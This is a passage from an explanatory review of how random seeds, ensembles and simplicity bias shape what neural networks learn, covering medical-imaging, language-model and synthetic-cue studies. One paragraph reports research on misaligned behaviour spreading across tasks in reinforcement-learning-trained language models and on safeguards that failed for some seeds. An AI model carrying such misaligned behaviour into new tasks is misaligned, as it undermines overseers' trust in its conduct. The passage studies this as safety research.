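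*Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports a similar pattern for five networks that outline polyps in images of the bowel. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The networks averaged 0.915 and 0.918 on two familiar collections, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.006. They averaged 0.765 and 0.744 on two unfamiliar ones.

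The table compares the drop in the average score with the standard deviation across seeds on the unfamiliar data. For the polyp networks, the familiar score is the average of the two familiar collections.

| Test | Score on familiar data | Score on unfamiliar data | Standard deviation between seeds, unfamiliar data | Drop divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pixelated images | 75.9% | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 23 |
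| Retinal grading, Messidor-2 | 0.882 | 0.410 | 0.057 | 8 |
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.014 | 11 |
| Polyps, ETIS-LaribPolypDB | 0.917 | 0.744 | 0.020 | 9 |

The standard deviations in the medical rows are rough estimates because they are based on only four or five seeds. A rare seed that produced a much better network could easily be missing from such small samples.

The balance between seed effects and shared failure can also change within a single project. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* examines two competing systems that outline brain tumours. For the tumour core in BraTS-Africa, an external collection of scans, detectors identical except for their seed differed as much as the two systems did. For the whole tumour, the seed had a far smaller effect than the choice of system. With only one training run per system, a chance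 difference could therefore look like an improvement on the tumour core, though probably not on the whole tumour.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated this problem for medical imaging in general. They found that seed variability of only about 1% substantially increases the evidence needed to show that one model is better than another.

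### Stable averages and unstable individual predictions

The spread in accuracy does not fully measure how much networks differ, because two networks can have the same accuracy but make errors on different patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times and tracked the risk assigned to each person. They used simulated data and records of heart attack patients, for whom the models predicted the risk of death within 30 days.

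They report two measures for each patient: the width of the range that contains the central 95% of predicted risks across the 100 runs, and the pairwise disagreement between runs about the decision at a given risk threshold.

In the simulations, the models performed almost identically by the usual measures. With 5,000 training examples, their average accuracies were all between 74.0% and 74.1%. But the neural networks' predictions for individuals were much less stable than logistic regression's. Changing only the random seed changed the networks' predictions about as much as drawing a new training set. Predictions were least stable for people at intermediate risk, near the threshold where a small change in the prediction could alter their treatment.

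This supports the view that seeds find different functions, even on ordinary data, though it doesn't tell us whether the networks used different cues.

Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is comparable. That is sensible advice for a doctor who wants consistent decisions, but a stable model can hide ambiguity from someone who wants to detect it. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given dataset (with the usual penalty on large weights), and a standard solver finds it from any starting point. The members of an ensemble that varied only the seed would therefore agree completely, even if two cues predicted the label equally well. Their agreement would come from the method and would not show whether the data ruled out other answers.

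*Uncertain but Useful* (2025) suggests that varying the random seed is at least a reasonable way to measure the instability of training. It examines FastSurfer, a neural network meant to replace an older program for analysing brain scans. Tiny numerical differences during training affected FastSurfer's results at least as much as they affected the older program's, and the resulting variation correlated with the variation from changing the seed.

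### Language models

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so large sets of models that differ only in their random seed are rare. The most extensive public set is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), all tiny by current standards.

Van der Wal and colleagues describe training as largely stable. Nearly all models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, despite being trained with different seeds. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in training loss.

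The individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With four equally popular options per question, two models would choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. So models with the same average score often answered different questions correctly.

Agreement was highest early in training, when kappa reached about 0.7 and the models had only just begun to do better than random guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models agreed because they were all giving the same wrong default answer. Agreement fell as the models learned more. An engineer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted these models most when they were still performing poorly.

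Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds in the study, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written questions, rather than to real differences between the models. Unreliable testing could also explain part of the earlier range from 0.3 to 0.7 in BERT's gender results. Test noise is unlikely to explain the whole range, because networks from the same pretraining run resembled each other, which noise alone would not cause.

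Fine-tuned models can also have the same average accuracy but give different individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but give the same prediction for only 20% of the test examples, the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy. In its experiments on standard language benchmarks, both overall scores and the consistency of individual predictions varied considerably.

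*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests language models for biases like those that psychologists find in human judgement. The fine-tuning seed affected how strong the biases were more than which biases the models had. Their strength varied moderately across three seeds, but the scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fully fine-tuned model.

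Seeds can also affect when a behaviour appears. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests ways to stop models trained with reinforcement learning from carrying misaligned behaviour learned on one task over to others. Without intervention, misaligned behaviour rose almost to its maximum. In the single-task runs, its onset varied widely between seeds, which the average curves concealed. All but one of the interventions tested in those runs failed for at least one seed, so a single-seed trial could have made an unreliable safeguard look effective.

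Some differences between seeds shrink as models grow. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the PolyPythias models to study when abilities appear. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Among the smaller models, only some seeds ever learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded, and the larger models tended to learn earlier.

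Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words or numbers a model uses to predict the next one. They took a model from just before it acquired the ability and replaced its attention patterns with those from slightly later in the same run. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was learning which earlier inputs to use.

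*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that seeds split because small models have limited capacity. Abilities compete for that capacity, and the starting weights and data order influence which ones a model learns. Larger models may have room for all of them. If two cues compete in the same way, a larger model might learn both, which would make models trained from different seeds more alike. But when one cue already predicts every label, as colour does in the digits example, there is no obvious reason why spare capacity would lead a model to learn the other.

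## The view that members learn the same simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on datasets in which several cues predicted the label and one was simpler than the rest. The networks relied on the simplest cue alone, although a large network has room to learn several at once. When they combined such networks into ensembles, the members had all learned that cue and made the same mistakes, even though we might expect different seeds to produce different mixtures of cues.

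### Cues with a known order of simplicity

To test whether networks prefer simple cues, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on what networks prefer. Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. Most of their examples are lists of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label. Each number, or coordinate, is a separate cue of one of two kinds:

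- In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. One cut at zero separates them.
- In a slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in separate bands along the line. With three slabs, the negatives lie in the middle and the positives on both sides, so a classifier needs two cuts. Five slabs require four cuts, and seven require six.

One dataset combines a linear coordinate with 49 five-slab coordinates. Another combines a five-slab coordinate with 49 seven-slab ones, to test whether networks still prefer the simplest cue when it isn't linear. In both, every coordinate predicts the label perfectly, so the data are underspecified. A random rotation of the data spreads each cue over all 50 inputs.

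For a more realistic test, they made each image by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class shows a zero above a car, and the other shows a one above a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear coordinate and the photograph to the slabs, although here the digit is judged simpler by intuition rather than by counting pieces.

### The randomisation test

To find out which cues a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues scramble some coordinates of the test data. Each example keeps its label and other coordinates but takes the scrambled ones from another example drawn at random. For the coloured digits, this would mean repainting each test digit in the colour of another. With two equally common labels, about half the examples receive values that point to the wrong label, which makes them conflict inputs.

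If a network relies only on the scrambled cues, its accuracy falls to 50%. If it ignores them, its accuracy stays the same and its raw outputs hardly change. The outputs need checking too, because a weakly used cue can shift a network's confidence without changing the label it predicts.

The researchers scrambled the simplest cue in one test and all the other cues in another. They scored the results mainly by AUC, which measures how well the network's outputs separate positive from negative examples. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

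### What the networks ignored

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks behaved alike on the two synthetic datasets. Scrambling the simplest cue reduced their AUC to about 0.5, while scrambling the other 49 left it at 1.0. In a larger test, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on one simple coordinate and ignored 249 complex ones. In about half of the scrambled examples, all 249 complex coordinates indicated the opposite label from the simple one, and the network still predicted the label indicated by the simple coordinate.

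The networks could learn the slabs. When the researchers removed the simplest coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the other coordinates.

The researchers trained four standard architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on the joined images. All four used only the digits. Their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 with the digits scrambled and 1.00 with the photographs scrambled. The result held for three pairings of digits and photographs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the test and finds the same pattern, with accuracy of 48.05% when the digits were scrambled and 99.85% when the photographs were scrambled.

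GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, so they are a slightly weaker cue than the digits, which allow 100%. The slab data are therefore the cleaner test of what networks do when two cues predict equally well.

Shah and colleagues then varied the training setup to see whether the preference would persist. They tried four activation functions and three optimisers (rules for adjusting weights to reduce error). They also made the starting weights up to ten times larger or smaller than usual, and applied dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The networks still relied only on the simplest cue.

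Starting from a network that had already learned the slabs did help. The researchers blended that network's weights with random ones, then trained the blend on data that included a linear coordinate. When at least half of the blend was random, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate. When less was random, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even a network that started entirely from slab weights came to use the linear coordinate as well.

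The networks also relied on the simplest cue when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the researchers added noise to the linear coordinate so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while 49 seven-slab coordinates still predicted all of them. They searched 180 combinations of training settings for each of six fully connected networks. The best versions scored between 94% and 95% on test data, and the randomisation test showed that they used only the noisy coordinate. Perfect accuracy was possible on this dataset, so these networks belong to the near-optimal set only if its tolerance is large.

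### The ensemble experiment

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues test whether training several networks from different seeds solves the problem. They train fully connected networks on two kinds of data, with samples small enough that individual networks overfit but still do better than chance.

The control dataset contained only five-slab coordinates, all equally simple and perfectly predictive. Networks trained on it relied on different coordinates because they started from different random weights. The other dataset had a much noisier linear coordinate than before, along with several perfectly predictive seven-slab coordinates. Every network trained on it relied on the linear coordinate.

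| Training data | Cue the members learned | One network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several equally simple slabs | Different slabs | about 75% | about 90% | about 95% |
| One noisy linear coordinate and several perfect slabs | The same linear coordinate | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The gains on the equally simple slabs are about as large as they could be if the members' errors were unrelated. Suppose five networks are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another, and we take a majority vote. The chance that at least three are right is

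10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

The same calculation for ten networks, with ties broken at random, gives 95%. The experiment's figures are approximate, but they suggest that the members made nearly independent mistakes.

On the other dataset, 75% is the most that any network could achieve with the linear coordinate. The noise level was 50%, which means that half of the examples had values near zero that revealed nothing about their label. A network can get the clear half right and must guess on the rest, so its expected accuracy is

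0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

Averaging could not raise accuracy above 75% as long as the members used only that coordinate. The plateau therefore shows that the ensemble failed to use the slabs, but not that its members agreed, since they could have guessed differently on the unclear half and still averaged 75%. The evidence that they agreed comes from Shah and colleagues, who compared the members' errors directly and found that they misclassified the same examples because they had learned essentially the same decision boundary.

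Two members that each err on 25% of test inputs would disagree on 37.5% of them if their errors were independent, and on none if their errors coincided exactly. The latter is another case where disagreement is far below the error rate.

One weakness of the experiment as a test of underspecification is its small sample. Individual networks reached only about 75% on data with only five-slab coordinates, so they may have lacked the examples to learn seven-slab ones well. The earlier experiment with a 95% predictive linear coordinate removes much of this concern. Its 40,000 examples were enough for networks to learn the seven-slab coordinates perfectly when the linear one was absent, but the networks did not use them when it was present.

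The other weakness is that the slabs were the better predictor, whereas underspecification concerns cues that predict equally well. On the data where all cues were perfect, each network already scored 100%, so an ensemble could not improve accuracy. However, the randomisation scores on that data barely varied between runs, so we expect an ensemble of those networks to share the simplest cue too.

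### What the view implies for ensembles

In what Shah and colleagues call extreme simplicity bias, networks rely exclusively on the simplest feature and remain invariant to all the complex ones, however predictive those are. An ensemble of such networks is also invariant to the complex features. The researchers suggest that when ensembles improve accuracy in practice, they do so by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex features such as shape.

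This view is compatible with the finding that different seeds produce different functions. The seed can determine which of several equally simple cues a network uses. If each of five members relied on one of 50 equally simple slabs, selected at random, all five would rely on the same slab in only about one ensemble in six million. If one cue is simpler than the rest, the seed doesn't affect which cue is used. For the coloured digits, if colour is simpler than shape, no seed produces a shape-reliant network (q is zero).

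### Theory for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also prove that a small network will prefer the linear cue. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. Only the weights into the hidden layer change during training.
- The inputs have d coordinates. The first equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a three-slab coordinate, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. The rest are noise.
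- The starting weights are small and random, and the number of training examples is at least proportional to d².
- Training makes a small number of large steps, each on new examples.

With high probability, the trained network has almost no test error, and its weights on the linear coordinate are at least about √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate. The slab weights hardly move from their starting values because positive examples at +1 and −1 pull them in opposite directions. The probability covers the random starting weights, so nearly every seed produces a network that relies on the linear coordinate.

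The theorem allows very wide networks, so limited capacity is not the explanation. But it describes a trend for inputs with many coordinates, and we can't apply it directly to networks of ordinary size. The constants in the proof, taken literally, require more than 10^300 coordinates.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The data can have any number of complex coordinates with a wide range of distributions, provided that all the coordinates are independent given the label. Exactly one coordinate, the linear one, must separate the classes with a single threshold, and at least one other must separate them with a more complicated boundary. The network is infinitely wide and is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network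 depends only on the linear coordinate.

An infinitely wide network contains every possible starting unit in fixed proportions, so every seed gives the same starting network. The theorem therefore implies that all members would compute the same function. Because the theorem assumes infinite width, it can't be used to estimate how often a network of finite width would depart from that function.

Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect in real photographs. They passed the images through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and then trained a network with one hidden layer on those numbers. In a task of telling a fish from a breed of dog, the small network was 93% accurate and depended mainly on a single direction in the 2,048-dimensional space. Swapping the images' components along that direction reduced accuracy to 50%, while swapping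 everything else reduced it only to 90%. A new network trained without that direction still reached 91%, so other good cues were available.

They then trained the small network again from scratch and compared its mistakes with those of the original. Their measure of mistake diversity is

1 − (mistakes the two networks share) / (mistakes of the network that makes fewer).

The two networks shared nearly all their mistakes, which differed by only 0% to 6.6% across four datasets. Both networks received the same 2,048 numbers from the same ResNet-50, which could account for some of the overlap. Morwani and colleagues explain that the theorem is difficult to extend to deeper networks because nobody has established precisely which solution training reaches in them.

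### How far the result extends

Shah and colleagues "conjecture" that these problems occur more widely across datasets and domains. Their strongest evidence comes from mostly small networks trained on synthetic data, with an order of simplicity that they built in. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, points out that the number of linear pieces is hard to determine outside toy datasets. Other measures of simplicity bias rely on carefully controlled data, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025). In an ordinary photograph, we can't count the pieces needed to recognise an animal by its background or by its outline. Calling whichever cue the networks learn "the simplest" would make the claim circular.

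The number of pieces also can't be the only factor. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tests networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, favoured the digit when the pixel was faint but switched to the pixel when it was bright. Brightening a pixel doesn't change how many pieces a network needs to read it, so a shortcut may need to be prominent as well as simple.

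The choice of optimiser may matter more than Shah and colleagues found. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They used joined images in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. They divided the test images into four groups by digit and photograph. Accuracy on each network's worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Adam weakened the bias, but the networks trained with it still relied mostly on the digit.

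Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of each network on images in which the four groups were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The earlier layers had evidently learned a good deal about the photographs, but this information had little effect on the original outputs. Disagreement compares only ensemble members' outputs, so it would not reveal this information.

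The amount of training data matters when the complex cue is the better predictor. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length is

(bits to describe the rule) + (bits to correct what the rule leaves uncertain).

The noisy linear coordinate in the ensemble experiment leaves half of the labels completely uncertain, so encoding the labels with it takes an average of 0.5 bits per example. If a slab rule that predicts every label takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the linear rule, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 2,000 examples. If both cues predict every label, the slab rule doesn't save any bits on the labels, so the simpler rule gives the shorter description however much data we collect. In tests on partly synthetic data, Marty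 and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex cues in the order this theory predicts.

Paren reports a similar effect with cues based on parity, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity becomes harder to learn as the number of bits grows. A simple fully connected network and a transformer were each trained on data with two such cues that differed in length and reliability. Given at least 80,000 examples, both learned to use the more reliable cue in every combination tested. Networks may therefore rely less on simple but noisy cues as datasets grow, but this result gives no reason to expect the same for simple cues that predict the label perfectly.

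Evidence from larger models is mixed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of image networks and tested them on data from a different distribution. Ensembles whose members differed only in random seed did much better than a single larger network, which suggests that the members had learned partly different features.

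*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It examines small add-on modules, trained from 15 seeds, that adapt one pretrained model to predict brain activity. The weight changes from different seeds were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but their effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over seeds brought almost no improvement. All 15 modules shared the same pretrained model, so their similarity doesn't show whether members trained from scratch would also be similar. Neither of these results comes from a test with conflict inputs.

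## Why the simplest cue wins from almost every starting point

Different seeds start the members of an ensemble at very different weights, yet in experiments by Shah and colleagues all the members learned to rely on the same cue. There are three main explanations. The first is that training learns the simple cue quickly, which leaves little error for a second cue to correct. The second is that networks relying on the simple cue fill most of the weight space that fits the data, so a random start usually leads to one of them. The third is that all members share an architecture that favours simple functions before training begins. These explanations differ on how much the seed can affect which cue a network learns.

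### A linear model with two cues

A model with only two weights is enough to show how training can favour a shortcut. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let a be a shortcut that matches y with probability p. The input is the pair

(b_c·y, b_s·a),

where b_c and b_s set how large the reliable cue and the shortcut appear in the input. The model multiplies the two numbers by its weights w_c and w_s, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where the score is that total.

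When both weights are zero, the model gives each label a probability of one half. One gradient step of size η on the whole dataset then produces the weights

w_c = η·b_c/2 and w_s = η·b_s(2p − 1)/2.

The factor 2p − 1 appears because examples with a mismatched shortcut push w_s the other way. If b_c = 1, b_s = 3 and p = 0.95, the weights are 0.5η and 1.35η. For a conflict input with y = +1 and a = −1, the score is

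0.5η × 1 − 1.35η × 3 = −3.55η.

The model predicts the wrong label, even though the reliable cue is always right and the shortcut is wrong one time in twenty. In general, after the first step the model misclassifies conflict inputs whenever b_s²(2p − 1) > b_c². Cue size is squared because a larger cue receives a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger input. With b_s = 3, the model misclassifies these inputs if the shortcut matches the label more than about 56% of the time.

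The seed can affect this model only through its starting weights. The loss is convex, so training moves towards the same final direction from any start. When p is below 1, that direction uses only the reliable cue. The model soon fits the ordinary examples, and the conflict examples it still gets wrong then account for much of the remaining loss, so the model slowly shifts towards the reliable cue. Starting from zero with steps of size 0.1, it labels ordinary examples correctly after one step but needs more than 200 steps to label conflict examples correctly. If an engineer stops training early, every seed with small starting weights gives a model that relies on the shortcut.

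If p = 1, as in the coloured-digit example, the training set has no conflict examples. Every gradient points in the direction (1, 3), so a model that starts from zero keeps its weights in that ratio and always gets conflict inputs wrong. Any difference in the starting weights at right angles to that direction persists, because the gradients never change it, but it has to be large to matter. Suppose training stops when the score on ordinary examples reaches 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence. A model that starts with no weight on the shortcut will then label conflict inputs correctly only if its starting weight on the reliable cue is above 2.2. Starting weights of about 0.1 are far too small for any seed to do this.

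Both cues in this model are linear, so b_s represents the shortcut's prominence, not its complexity. The early behaviour carries over to some neural networks. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that a wide network with one hidden layer is nearly linear early in training. With high probability, the shortcut's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its correlation with the label and its squared size, as in the two-weight model.

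A second theorem covers a slightly later stage and depends on each cue's noise-to-signal ratio, its variability divided by its size. If few examples break the pattern and the shortcut's ratio is a twentieth of the reliable cue's, the reliable cue contributes at most about 0.07 to an output whose target is 1, ignoring terms that shrink as the dataset and input dimension grow. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, colour determined almost all of its output until about the second pass through the data.

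Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, obtain the same kind of condition for very wide networks. If the shortcut's strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the reliable cue's strength, the network's average output on conflict examples has the wrong sign early in training. The average is over random starting weights, so an unusual seed could behave differently. The theorem doesn't cover later training.

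### Gradient starvation

The two-weight model also shows why a second cue may never catch up. With p = 1, a single step of size 1 gives weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and a score of 5 on every training example. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. That probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the gradient is about 75 times weaker. In the linear model this slows both weights equally. A neural network, however, may need many steps to build a detector for a complex cue, and by then the simple cue may have removed most of the error needed to train that detector.

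*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. They divide what a very wide network can learn into separate features. Each feature has a strength s, and the trained network has a response z to it, which measures how much the network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

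dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In other words, strengthening feature 1 makes the trained network use feature 2 less, although feature 2 itself hasn't changed.

They prove that this happens when two features overlap slightly in the examples that contain them, one feature is stronger, and training uses cross-entropy loss (logistic loss for two labels) with a penalty on large weights. Networks this wide behave like linear models in their weights, so the penalised loss has a single minimum and the seed doesn't affect where training ends.

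Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. The boundaries they show are averages over ten runs. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

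They also used the original coloured digits, on which colour predicts the label better than shape does. Over ten runs, models trained in the ordinary way averaged 23.7% accuracy on the test set that reverses the link between colour and label, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on large weights with one on large outputs. This penalises high confidence, so some error remains on each example and other cues continue to receive a gradient. Accuracy on the reversed test set rose to 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The improved networks had still learned colour, and followed it when given coloured images with no digit, but they were less confident about it, so shape could outweigh it. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which would not be possible if the shortcut were unknown.

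A similar pattern appeared in photographs of faces. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond hair from dark hair on a dataset in which only 0.85% of the images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men, where the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.7 points. Adding a version of the output penalty to the loss raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, a far larger effect than changing the seed had.

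Starvation widens any lead that a cue gains early in training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that image networks learn either from a few low-frequency components (broad patches of light and dark) or from many high-frequency ones (fine detail). Once a network begins to use the low-frequency components, they starve the others. If one cue is much faster to learn, it should take the lead from nearly every seed. If two cues are about equally fast, small differences in the starting weights could decide which one leads. This would explain why Shah and colleagues' networks split among equally simple slabs.

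### The share of weight space each cue occupies

The second explanation treats training as roughly a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data. If 999 in 1,000 of those settings rely on colour, and training finds each kind of setting in proportion to its share, about 999 in 1,000 seeds will produce a network that relies on colour.

Scimeca and colleagues studied this with their diagonal training set, in which every cue predicts the label equally well. The images showed simple shapes that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, and there were three labels. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 (a small residual network) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. All three relied mainly on colour, with close to 100% accuracy when colour defined the correct answer. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about a third on the other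 cues, which is the score a network would get if it used only colour. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between starts.

On photographs of faces, no cue dominated in this way. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three accounted for their perfect accuracy on ordinary images. They probably also used another cue that the researchers had not labelled.

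Solutions that rely on the other cues do exist. Scimeca and colleagues found them by training on the full grid of combinations, with the chosen cue as the correct label. The resulting networks also fit the diagonal set. The researchers then compared how much space surrounds each kind of solution, in three ways:

- They moved a ResNet20's weights a random distance from a solution and retrained it on the diagonal set. Networks that began near a colour solution returned to colour even from far away, while those that began near other solutions gradually switched to colour as the distance grew.
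- They built paths of near-zero loss between solutions. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks relied on colour until close to the orientation end.
- They measured how steeply the loss rises around each solution. It rose gently around colour solutions and sharply around orientation solutions.

These measurements are of distances and slopes, not of the fraction of weight space that each cue occupies. Scimeca and colleagues infer from them that colour solutions are far more abundant. The inference is plausible because small differences in width become enormous differences in volume when there are many weights. If two regions were balls in 100,000 dimensions and one had a radius 1% larger, its volume would be about 10^432 times larger. Real basins are not balls, though, so the distances can't be converted into a probability for each cue.

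To explain the difference in abundance, they measured each cue's complexity as the number of weights in the smallest ResNet20 variant that could learn it with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Weights needed | ResNet20's order of preference | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

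Ranking the cues from simplest to most complex gives exactly the order of preference, though there are only four cues. Ranking them by basin size puts shape ahead of scale, so basin size is a slightly worse guide to preference.

The link between complexity and volume comes from earlier work on networks with random weights. The probability p(f) that random weights compute a particular function f obeys an approximate upper limit,

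p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a = 1, the limit for a function that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times lower.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the preference for simple functions among those that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. There are 2^128 such functions, and the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random would almost certainly be complex. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times. With small starting weights, as complexity increased, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions rose, so simple and complex functions turned up about equally often overall. With starting weights eight times larger,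 the preference for simple functions was weaker, and complex functions dominated.

The researchers then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. There are 2^64 functions that fit those 64 examples perfectly, and the networks learned many different ones. But with small starting weights, the most common function was typically simpler than the one the researchers were trying to teach. Networks with different seeds can therefore learn different functions and still share a bias, because simple functions are much more likely to be learned.

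Mingard and colleagues also found that trained networks closely matched a calculation that made no use of gradient descent. All functions that fit the training data perfectly are equally consistent with it, so their relative probabilities after training should be the same as before. We can apply this to the coloured digits by treating each cue as a single function. The share of seeds that produce shape-reliant networks would be

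q = P(shape) / (P(shape) + P(colour)),

where P is the probability under random weights. If the shape rule takes ten more bits to describe and each extra bit halves the probability, q is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. This is only an illustration, because Mingard and colleagues did not test competing cues and many different functions could rely on shape.

The calculation also assumes that training preserves the proportions found among random weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, show that this depends on how the network is trained. They trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the scale of the starting weights, with ten seeds for each setting. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy stayed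 above 99.5%. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) barely changed the gap. With Adam, the gap between the best and worst scales was 4.3 points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it.

Modern training recipes can therefore erase at least one influence of the starting weights, so counting random networks is an incomplete guide to what trained ones will do. The preference for simple functions may still remain, since training may add a similar preference. The result also doesn't show how much individual seeds matter, because Das and colleagues compared averages over seeds at different scales.

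### What the members have in common

The seed changes a network's weights but not its design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that much of the preference for simple functions comes from that design, especially the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. They gave networks random weights, computed outputs on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how rapidly the outputs fluctuated.

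Almost every network with rectified linear units computed a simple function, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh (an S-shaped curve), Gaussian or sine activations, the function's complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Width had no effect, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks with plenty of spare capacity still did not use complex cues.

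The researchers tested whether this affects shortcuts by placing a band of coloured pixels beside each handwritten digit. In training, both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted a numerical target. At test time, one cue still predicted the target and the other was random. The researchers adjusted the complexity of tanh, Gaussian and sine networks by multiplying the input to each activation by a constant. With small constants, the networks learned colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest at intermediate constants and fell at large ones. Shah and colleagues had tried four activation functions and seen no change in which cue the networks used, but here the researchers also varied how nonlinear the activations were.

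A network may be able to represent a complex function and still be unlikely to learn it. Teney and colleagues took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started training from weights that computed a complex one. Even from that start, training did not produce a complex solution.

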